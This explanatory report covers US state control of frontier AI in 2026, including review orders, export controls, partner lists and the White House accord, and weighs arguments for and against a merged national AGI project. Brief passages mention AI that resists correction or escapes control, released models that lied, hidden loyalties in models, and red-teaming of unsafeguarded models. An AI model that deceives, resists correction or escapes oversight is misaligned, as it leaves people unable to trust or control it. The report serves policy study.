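# AI safety strategy when governments take control of frontier AI

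## What state control means and how far it had gone by December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the work of building them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from a liberal US think tank, defines a frontier model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least matches the most advanced existing models, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models in the United States, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. During 2026 the US government began to influence when some of these companies could release their models and to whom. Since at least 2024, writers have discussed what developers, safety researchers and advocates should do if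 a government goes further and takes charge of building the models.

Two risks motivate that writing. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody corrects or stops it. Misuse is the risk that whoever holds a capable system uses it against other people, for example by breaking into computer networks, making biological weapons or crushing political opponents. A government takeover affects both risks. It could keep a dangerous model away from criminals and foreign spies, and it could slow a race that no company dares to leave on its own. But it would also give the means of misuse to a government, which already has an army and a police force.

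### The ladder of control

State control means a government's power over the building, release or use of frontier AI, whether or not the government owns the developer. It comes in degrees, and five rungs cover most of what people have proposed or tried:

1. Voluntary review: a developer lets officials test a model before release, and may decline without penalty.
2. De facto licensing: no law requires approval, but in practice developers wait for the government's consent before they release a model.
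3. Compelled contracts: the government makes a developer supply its models, or supply them on the government's terms. In the United States an obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to serve national defence, for example by putting government orders ahead of those of other customers.
4. Part-ownership: the government holds shares in the developer, with or without a say in its decisions.
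5. A merged national project: the government combines the frontier work of several companies into one project and directs it. The merging itself goes by the name of consolidation.

A government does not have to take these steps in order, and a higher step does not always give it more power over a particular decision. Officials with a small shareholding in a company may have less say over a model's release than officials who can threaten to restrict its export.

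Most of the literature is American because the companies with the clearest lead are American, so the US government is best placed to take them over. Many of the writers also address US officials, and the precedent they debate most, the Manhattan Project, was the US programme that built the first atomic bomb.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of state control, an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. It predicted the fullest form of state control, in which the US government would soon gather all frontier research into a Manhattan Project for AI. Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, thought this unlikely. They expected officials to use one policy lever after another as their national-security worries grew, and to gain a great deal of control without having to own the companies.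 They called this process soft nationalization, and they predicted it without endorsing it.

Their reasons were largely practical. The industry had more than $1 trillion in private investment. Google, Microsoft and Meta had tied their AI work so closely to the rest of their business that removing it would wreck their long-term plans and share prices. A full takeover might also have to include the chipmaker Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. They thought the government wanted control only over certain things, such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and could get it more cheaply without a full takeover. They outlined thirteen sets of levers, including oversight of a lab's daily operations, limits on deployment and customers, control over computing power, staff vetting, secrecy rules for research, and shareholdings. Washington would combine these to suit each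 crisis and keep full nationalization as a last resort.

Readers objected at the time that these obstacles apply to an ordinary industry in ordinary times. A government that came to believe AI would decide the country's fate would probably find the money and change the law, or would use so many other controls at once that the difference from nationalization would no longer matter. Cheng and Katzke allowed that nationalization might come eventually. The disagreement is about how alarmed a government will get, and how quickly.

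The gradual account of state control has so far fit events in the United States well, though the steps came sooner than in its illustrative scenarios. The mildest of those scenarios is set in early 2027, but officials were already limiting who could use new models by the middle of 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took office promising to stay out of the AI industry's way. Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, unsettled that position because its skill at finding security holes in computer systems alarmed Washington. Officials drafted an executive order, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reported that he called the event off because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of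 the American lead over China. In an earlier outline, officials had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reported that the figure had dropped to 30 days by the time Trump signed on 2 June.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes how developers can give the government early access to frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted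 partners, whom the developer and officials choose together. Because the 30 days come before the partners get the model, the public may wait longer than a month.

Trump also wrote into section 3 that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, so it is not the ban on licensing by federal agencies that Defense One took it to be. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have required permits anyway, because he invoked no statute that would support a permit system and the courts would quickly block one without that backing. That is a good argument against permits under the order, but it does not apply to an agency that can cite its own statutory authority.

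*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, raises the opposite concern, that the review could be too weak to work. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria too narrowly, or a month could be too short to find the risks. The briefing also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of aligning systems with human values, towards security against outside attack. This matters for the two risks above because the benchmark measures cyber ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or one that resisted correction by its own developers, would not be covered on those grounds alone.

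Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. In it he told the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The government was thus becoming both a reviewer of frontier models and a large customer for them.

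### Export controls and partner lists

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had to suspend public access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* said the shutdown showed other developers that officials could halt a flagship product with little warning, through a closed process and under criteria never made public.

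Two weeks later OpenAI had a new series of models, GPT-5.6, ready for open release, but on 26 June it launched them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, quotes OpenAI objecting to such a process as a "long-term default" but defending its decision as the best way to reach wider access. By 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared the models for general release.

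CNBC then reported on 17 July, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House was deciding which companies and other organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar scheme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme named Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence of compulsion, but OpenAI's own account of the GPT-5.6 launch also suggests it, and Trump's order had already given officials a role in choosing partners, though as collaborators.

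Early access to a strong model is an advantage, and whoever chooses the partners decides who gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who quietly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Without public rules, outsiders would have no way to notice, which is why secrecy bothers people who might otherwise accept the review.

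### The August framework

The voluntary framework Trump had ordered was due on 1 August. In early August an official said the administration had finalized it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Several senators wrote to ask for details.

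More than a month later, on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the document still unpublished. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces count as one critic's view, but the fact that the framework was unpublished does not depend on him.

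### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the major AI companies at the White House, and two documents came out that day. One was an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, explains that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents. The US government thus uses the phrase for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. As part of the order, Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the deadline was about 28 November. If later rules use that definition, it could determine which systems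 they cover.

The other document was an agreement with industry. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for oversight staff to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also accepted outside assessments and a board-level committee to review progress reports. Nobody announced a means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

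Compared with the events of June and July, the accord looks like a move toward less state control, since it leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they let in. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the accord did not repeal anything, so the June order and the government's power to impose export controls remained in place.

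### What makes refusal costly

The June review, the August framework and the September accord are all formally voluntary, and the renaming order binds only federal agencies. The export controls on Anthropic's models were compulsory, and they are the main reason to doubt that the other measures are optional in practice. A developer that refuses a request now knows that officials can use other powers to take a finished product off the market. It cannot publicly cite the framework's criteria to show that it has met them. Meanwhile, a rival that cooperates may get its own model cleared first, and a few weeks' lead is worth a lot of money. A lawsuit might succeed, as Just Security's reasoning suggests, but still come too late to save the launch.

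Companies also have reason to fear retaliation. Since February the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic over the terms of a contract for classified systems, and has tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from military contracts. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. This guess about motive is plausible, but OpenAI's public statements neither confirm it nor rule it out. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

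The view that all this amounts to licensing extends beyond Trump's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, traces the problem to the June order itself, which its author had read from the start as an involuntary pre-approval regime labelled as voluntary. The Center for American Progress traces it to what officials did afterwards, which contradicted the order's text, and holds that no single step created the system. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a run of company-by-company interventions without clear rules. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6, but while the framework remains unpublished, it is harder to say whether the term describes a standing system.

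### The higher rungs

Government part-ownership of AI companies got as far as public discussion. On 5 June Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. By early July Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republican support for such stakes as hypocritical.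 A 5% stake would seldom let officials outvote other shareholders, but it would give the government a financial interest in companies whose models it reviews.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic falls near compelled contracts on the scale of state control, because the government used its buying power to press for the terms it wanted. A merged national project was still a proposal. The six companies that signed the September accord did so as separate firms, and most of them competed directly with one another.

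## Whether to welcome, shape or resist consolidation

At the end of 2026 the US government had not merged any frontier developers, so whether it should was still an open question. Some people welcome consolidation and want officials to bring it about, while others want to prevent it. A third group spends little effort on whether it happens and tries to shape it, so that a merged national project would at least be well run.

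Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Many of the writers expect AGI to take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which they call an intelligence explosion. They disagree about who should be in charge when that begins.

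### Welcoming a government project

Aschenbrenner described a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He had in mind something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, so the army would not necessarily employ the researchers.

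He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued for it. He thought companies needed the intelligence agencies' help to stop China from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also thought that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American military in check. And because no company dares to slow down while its rivals press on, he wanted one project that could get ahead of China and then "spend some of our lead" on safety. He was not confident that the government would do this competently, but he thought private companies would do worse, and he made the strong assumption that this would be true "regardless of the Administration".

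Calls to nationalize from the American left in 2026 were made for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, and he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

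Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to expropriate the AI companies. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a 2025 piece in his newsletter Forever Wars, he imagines a financial crash after which the companies ask for rescue. The government could then set contract prices just short of confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, and that a year later Congress let the president's power under the act to requisition property lapse. He would like Congress to restore that power, but concedes that the idea has little political support.

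Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a takeover only if investors lose faith in the two companies. The government would then turn their research arms into something like national laboratories under Congress and run their data centres like public utilities. One benefit they see is that the companies would stop duplicating each other's expensive training runs. They call AGI a fanciful goal, so they have no interest in winning a race to it.

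Aschenbrenner and the left therefore reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different premises. His argument depends on AGI being close and decisive in war. The arguments of Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders depend on private owners being less answerable to the public than a government would be, which could be true even if AGI never arrived. All of these arguments depend on the government running AI well. Public ownership also need not mean consolidation, since a government could own several AI companies and keep them separate.

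### Resisting a single winner

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects officials to favor particular companies, and companies to court officials instead of customers. He thinks the country would lose the private dynamism that gives it an edge over China. He also fears for free speech, because officials with a stake in a model could pressure its makers over its output. He opposes small government shareholdings as well as full ownership, and would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead.

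Thierer's best example is the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is good evidence that a government with a modest formal stake will use it for political ends. His older cases come from airlines and broadcasting, where slower innovation was clearly a loss. In AI, someone who fears losing control of the technology would count part of the slowdown as a gain. Thierer does not explain how taxes and general rules would deal with a model that its developer cannot control, so his argument is most persuasive to readers who already think that danger is small.

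Owen Cotton-Barratt's objection is moral, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. He argues that a project that gathers enough power to take over the world disempowers everyone else, even if its leaders mean well and people end up liking the result. He compares it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who try to use it for good. He thinks the corruption comes from isolation, since people behave decently partly because they depend on similarly powerful people who can push back. A dominant project would be free of that pressure and would also attract people who want power.

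Cotton-Barratt's case against a single project is deliberately one-sided. He allows that such a project may be unavoidable, or the best option, and mainly asks that whoever chooses it face up to its problems. His worry is about a project that wins outright. A merged American project with a Chinese rival a few months behind would have great power over Americans, but not yet the unrivalled power he warns about.

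### Shaping whatever comes

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is the fullest comparison of one project with several. By "western" they mostly mean American. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. But they expect whether projects merge to matter less than how good the merged project is, or how well the separate companies are regulated. They therefore recommend trying to improve both outcomes, starting with work that helps in either case, such as better protection for model weights.

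*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) instead assumes that the government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and looks for measures that would reduce the danger.

Some people would make the project international. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a 2026 note by William MacAskill, proposes a coalition of democracies in which the United States holds 52% of the votes but needs its partners' agreement for major decisions, so that no single country controls superintelligence. MacAskill has since become more hesitant, partly because he now expects a milder intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also notes the appeal of a global project, which would let developers who say they want to slow down do so together, but warns that the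 project could become powerful relative to any one of its member states.

### Racing

Davidson and Hadshar compare one project with several on racing, power concentration and information security. They expect that merging competing companies would reduce the incentive to hurry and skimp on safety, though by less than it first appears. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build products that customers trust.

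A reader who debated this with Davidson doubted that last part. The reader argued that companies had shared little safety research that was directly useful in products, and had later released models that blatantly lied, which customers used anyway because the models were so capable. Someone, apparently Davidson, replied accepting the point but doubting that a government project would do much better by default, and concluded that two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

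The bolder claim about racing is that pooling computing power would extend the United States' lead over China, and that a large lead would let it pause for a while at the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on speeding up now in order to pause later. MacAskill sees great value even in short pauses of a few months each, since by then AI systems could do much of the safety research.

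It is doubtful that pooling would speed up AI development much. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak rate, about $244 billion a year in today's money, could buy a training run around two years ahead of schedule. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so an Apollo-sized budget would add about a quarter. A merged project could gain more by taking over chips that the top labs do not use, but the businesses and researchers who now use those chips would lose them.

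Merging also has drawbacks. Another reader of the post pointed out that the pace of research depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and priorities, and that a badly run organisation with ten times the money might achieve less. Historical examples are hard to interpret. Some readers blamed concentrated public funding for slow progress in nuclear fusion, while others thought the necessary materials did not exist yet. The Manhattan Project does not show how merging affects research, because there were no rival bomb companies to merge.

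China's government might respond to American consolidation by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Schneier and Sanders say Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leading labs. If that is the whole lead, a pause longer than a few months would lose it.

The weakest part of the claim is that leaders would stop. A government that merged its AI companies to beat China would have told Congress, the public and its own staff that speed matters most, and Davidson and Hadshar think it might then find a pause harder to order, even with a longer lead. One reader replied that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people need convincing. A pause is easier to carry out with one project once it has been ordered, but in a race nobody may want to give the order. A larger lead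 helps only if the government planned from the start to use the extra time, and some critics doubt it would help even then, because they think racing is self-defeating.

Having more developers raises the risk of disaster even if they are not racing. If each project has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control, and one such AI is enough for disaster, then five independent projects carry about a 23% chance of disaster. Companies that use similar methods probably share the same flaws, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

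Davidson answered that more projects also mean more chances for somebody to find out how to build AI safely and show the others. He would rather have five projects of which two succeed than a single project with a two-in-five chance of success. Which is better depends mainly on whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Davidson thinks they could for the next few years, but concedes that this may change once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

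### Power concentration

The two Forethought researchers are confident that merging projects would concentrate power, but unsure by how much. With its rivals gone, a merged project would face fewer outsiders with the skill to spot wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker ones. Because there is only one president, a single project would work more closely with the White House than several companies could. At worst, a small group could use the project to take power permanently.

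How much worse a single project would be than the present depends on how concentrated power already is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that could eventually absorb the remaining developers. It concedes that this would concentrate power further, perhaps from four projects to one, but notes that power is already heavily concentrated. Consolidating into one project would, however, leave no others to compare it with.

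Good design might replace some of that. For instance, a merged project could license its models to many companies that compete to sell them. Davidson and Hadshar worry that such limits would be policy, which a government can reverse, whereas a company that cheats its customers risks losing them to a rival. They had seen no plan that was nearly strong enough.

Aschenbrenner argues that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies nuclear weapons. That is a fair point about weapons, but advanced AI also has civilian uses. Newspapers, courts, businesses and opposition parties might all come to need it for their work, and under a merged project they would depend on the government to provide it.

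How much these arguments matter also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many in the field do. One reader observed that the concentration of human power matters only if humans keep the power. Someone who puts the danger at 50% could accept every step of their analysis and still prefer merging if it reduced that danger.

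### Information security

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to justify the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If that is right, the current arrangement is bad, but that doesn't mean the companies have to merge. The government could protect several of them, or make them protect themselves. In the discussion under the Forethought post, one co-author expected that the government could guard two to five projects at the second-highest of five security levels, and perhaps at the highest.

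The usual reply is that thieves will target the weakest company. A reader illustrated this with invented numbers. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing from one merged project, they might have a 33% chance against each of three companies, because they must divide their effort. They would then have a 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%, chance of stealing from at least one. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison assumes that the three attempts are independent and that a theft from any one company does as much damage as a theft from the merged project. The number of companies also matters less if every company is secure enough.

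A merger would also invite more determined attacks. China would take it as a sign that Washington considers AGI decisive, and might attack before the defences were ready. A merged project could also be a larger target. Three companies might have 100 staff each, while a crash programme that replaced them might have 1,000, any of whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging would probably do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, the country Aschenbrenner most fears will steal them. The security case for merging depends on the government being able to guard one site well but not three.

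### How likely a merger is

Resisting consolidation makes sense only if it is avoidable. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues that governments will probably take control of AGI, and that people worried about AI have neglected the question. Security officials look further ahead than politicians, and laws on exports and military technology already give them considerable power. They may not even need to use it. Herd imagines two officials visiting each lab, asking its staff to keep them informed, and saying that they hope nothing formal will be necessary.

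Herd sees benefits in government control. Fewer developers would mean fewer chances for a reckless release or malicious use, and governments are often more patient than companies. But government control could also put AGI in dangerous hands and make the race between countries more hostile. Herd doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks the question needs careful work because telling officials how much AGI matters is one of the few ways worried people can influence what happens.

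The events of 2026 fit Herd's forecast fairly well. Officials took a good deal of control through export rules and reviews, but did not merge any AI companies. The subject also gets more attention than it used to.

A merger is a further step, and Davidson and Hadshar give reasons it may never happen. Rising costs will push some developers out, but as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, a second project can pay for itself. Governments can also get what they want through defence contracts. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that explosives, steel, electricity and computing all matter to armies, yet the government remained a customer for them. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reported that Altman said in March 2026 that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He also wanted a close partnership with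 government.

However, a merger might need less new legislation than people assume. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. A president could in effect forbid frontier training elsewhere by directing most advanced chips to one project, without nationalizing any company.

### A worked comparison

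Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what the choice of stance depends on. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a well-run merged project is worth 70, a badly run one 20, and several separate companies 50, on a scale where higher is better. Suppose also that the chance of consolidation is 30%, and that if it happens there is a 40% chance that the project is well run. The expected value is

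0.3 × (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20) + 0.7 × 50 = 47.

A merged project is worth 40 on average, which is 10 less than separate companies. Campaigners therefore add 0.2 if they cut the chance of consolidation by 2 percentage points. They add 0.75 if they raise the chance of good management by 5 points, because a well-managed project is worth 70 and a badly managed one only 20. Welcoming consolidation beats resisting it only if the chance of good management exceeds 60%, the point above which a merged project is worth more than 50.

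The 2-point and 5-point figures are guesses about how much the same effort would achieve. One reader of the Forethought post gave a reason to expect a difference. The president and a few close advisers would decide whether to merge the companies but leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. That sounds right, though nobody has measured it. The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

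| Assumption changed | Gain from resisting (2 points) | Gain from shaping (5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation is only 8% likely | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A well-run merged project is worth 46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Separate companies are worth 78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| A badly run merged project is worth −100 | 1.64 | 2.55 |
| Resisting moves the odds by 8 points, not 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
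| Shaping moves the odds by 1 point, not 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Fear of a tyrannical project raises the value of both resisting consolidation and managing it well, and shaping is still worth more than resisting. Pessimism about the government does not reverse that order on its own either. Even if a merged project were certain to be badly run, resisting would gain 0.6 and shaping 0.75.

The conclusion reverses in favor of resisting if even the best merged project is worth less than about 46, slightly less than separate companies are worth. Thierer would presumably value it that low. Resisting also comes out ahead if safeguards do not hold, so that years of careful design improve the odds by only a point. Davidson and Hadshar have a similar worry.

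The calculation leaves out their point that a government that would run a merged project badly would probably regulate separate companies badly too. Suppose the separate companies are worth 60 under a capable government and about 43 under an incapable one, which still averages 50. Then 5 more points of competence add about 1.3 instead of 0.75, because they help whether or not the companies merge. The chance of good management needed to welcome consolidation also rises, from 60% to 70%. Aschenbrenner's "regardless of the Administration" looks hard to justify here, because the chance of good management depends more on who is in office than on almost anything an outside researcher can do.

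### Whether preparing makes it likelier

People who plan for a merged project may help bring it about. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this charge against Aschenbrenner's forecast, arguing that describing AI as a contest for national survival encourages the extraordinary measures he claims only to predict. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The timing is circumstantial support for the charge, but it does not show that the commission got the idea from him. Officials imposed their first real controls in 2026, after a model turned out to be alarmingly good at hacking, and a demonstration like that probably influences them more than any essay.

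In the worked comparison, a merged project is worth 42.5 on average after 5 points of better management, still less than separate companies. As a rough estimate, preparation would cancel its own benefit if, as a side effect, it raised the chance of consolidation from 30% to 40%. A famous manifesto might conceivably do that. A technical paper on detecting hidden loyalties in a model almost certainly would not, and it would also help to police separate companies.

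Drafting a founding law falls between welcoming consolidation and resisting it. A finished draft could show Congress how much it would have to settle before a merger. But it could also make a merger look ready to go, and an official in a hurry might take the powers and drop the limits. Drafters can reduce that risk by writing the limits into the clauses that grant the powers, so that removing them would require visibly rewriting those clauses.

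### Holding more than one stance

The AI safety movement does not have to choose a single stance, because it consists of many organisations with different strengths. An advocacy group can publicly oppose a merger while engineers elsewhere work out how to keep one safe. If the government then goes ahead, there will be a plan that nobody would have made if everyone had spent the previous years resisting.

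However, officials who hear that safety researchers oppose a project and also want to staff it may distrust both their objections and their offers to help. When opponents say that a merged project cannot be made safe, officials will quote the safeguards that the opponents' own allies designed. These problems are worst when one organisation tries both to oppose a project and to staff it, especially if it tells different people different things.

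A conditional position avoids some of this. An organisation can publish tests for the founding law and announce that it will help with a merger if the law meets them and oppose it otherwise. It can then tell the press, Congress and the agencies the same thing. The weakness is that a government can accept conditions and abandon them once the companies have merged, a problem Davidson and Hadshar found in safeguards generally. The tests should therefore cover steps the government must take while the companies are still separate and can still refuse, such as passing the statute, appointing the overseers and letting auditors in.

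## Working with security agencies before a takeover

A laboratory that wants to set conditions for a merger, or to talk the government out of one, needs to know the officials who would carry it out. In Washington, they work in several parts of the government. The NSA decides which models fall under the June review. The Commerce Department runs a small centre that tests frontier models and is the companies' official point of contact. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, began checking in 2024 whether models reveal nuclear secrets. Since the September accord, the companies have also dealt with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

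If the government merged the AI companies, people from the security agencies would probably direct or supervise the resulting project. Some laboratories and safety researchers therefore try to be useful to these agencies beforehand, hoping that officials will consult them later.

### Testing agreements

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on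 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the centre's parent institute, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Under these agreements, a developer gives the centre access to a model before release, often with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do as well as how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings. Officials get an early look at abilities they could not build themselves. The developer gets advice from people who know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company has no way to learn, and safety researchers get a second opinion from someone with no commercial interest in the model. The drawback is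 that officials who may want those abilities for their own purposes see the model without its safeguards.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, says that neither federal agencies nor the companies have any legal duty to act on the centre's results. When officials restricted Mythos and Fable in June, the centre's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have run tests only days earlier. Those tests apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest between Treasury, the White House and several business leaders. The centre has kept testing since then, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can do little to update the figure of 40 or judge the quality of the work.

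Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to compel anyone either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. AISI publishes its views on where their practices fall short and hopes these will later inform formal standards. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. The budget comparison counts a loan that brings CAISI's total to about $15 million this year. Without the loan, CAISI has $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

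OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and credited the American centre with none. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at this work. That may be true, but a centre that tests in classified settings could also find problems that a company cannot publish.

### The nuclear filter

The best-documented joint project is a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the NNSA. It grew out of tests that began in April 2024, when the agency's experts started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or deliberately attacking the model to find out what it would reveal. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

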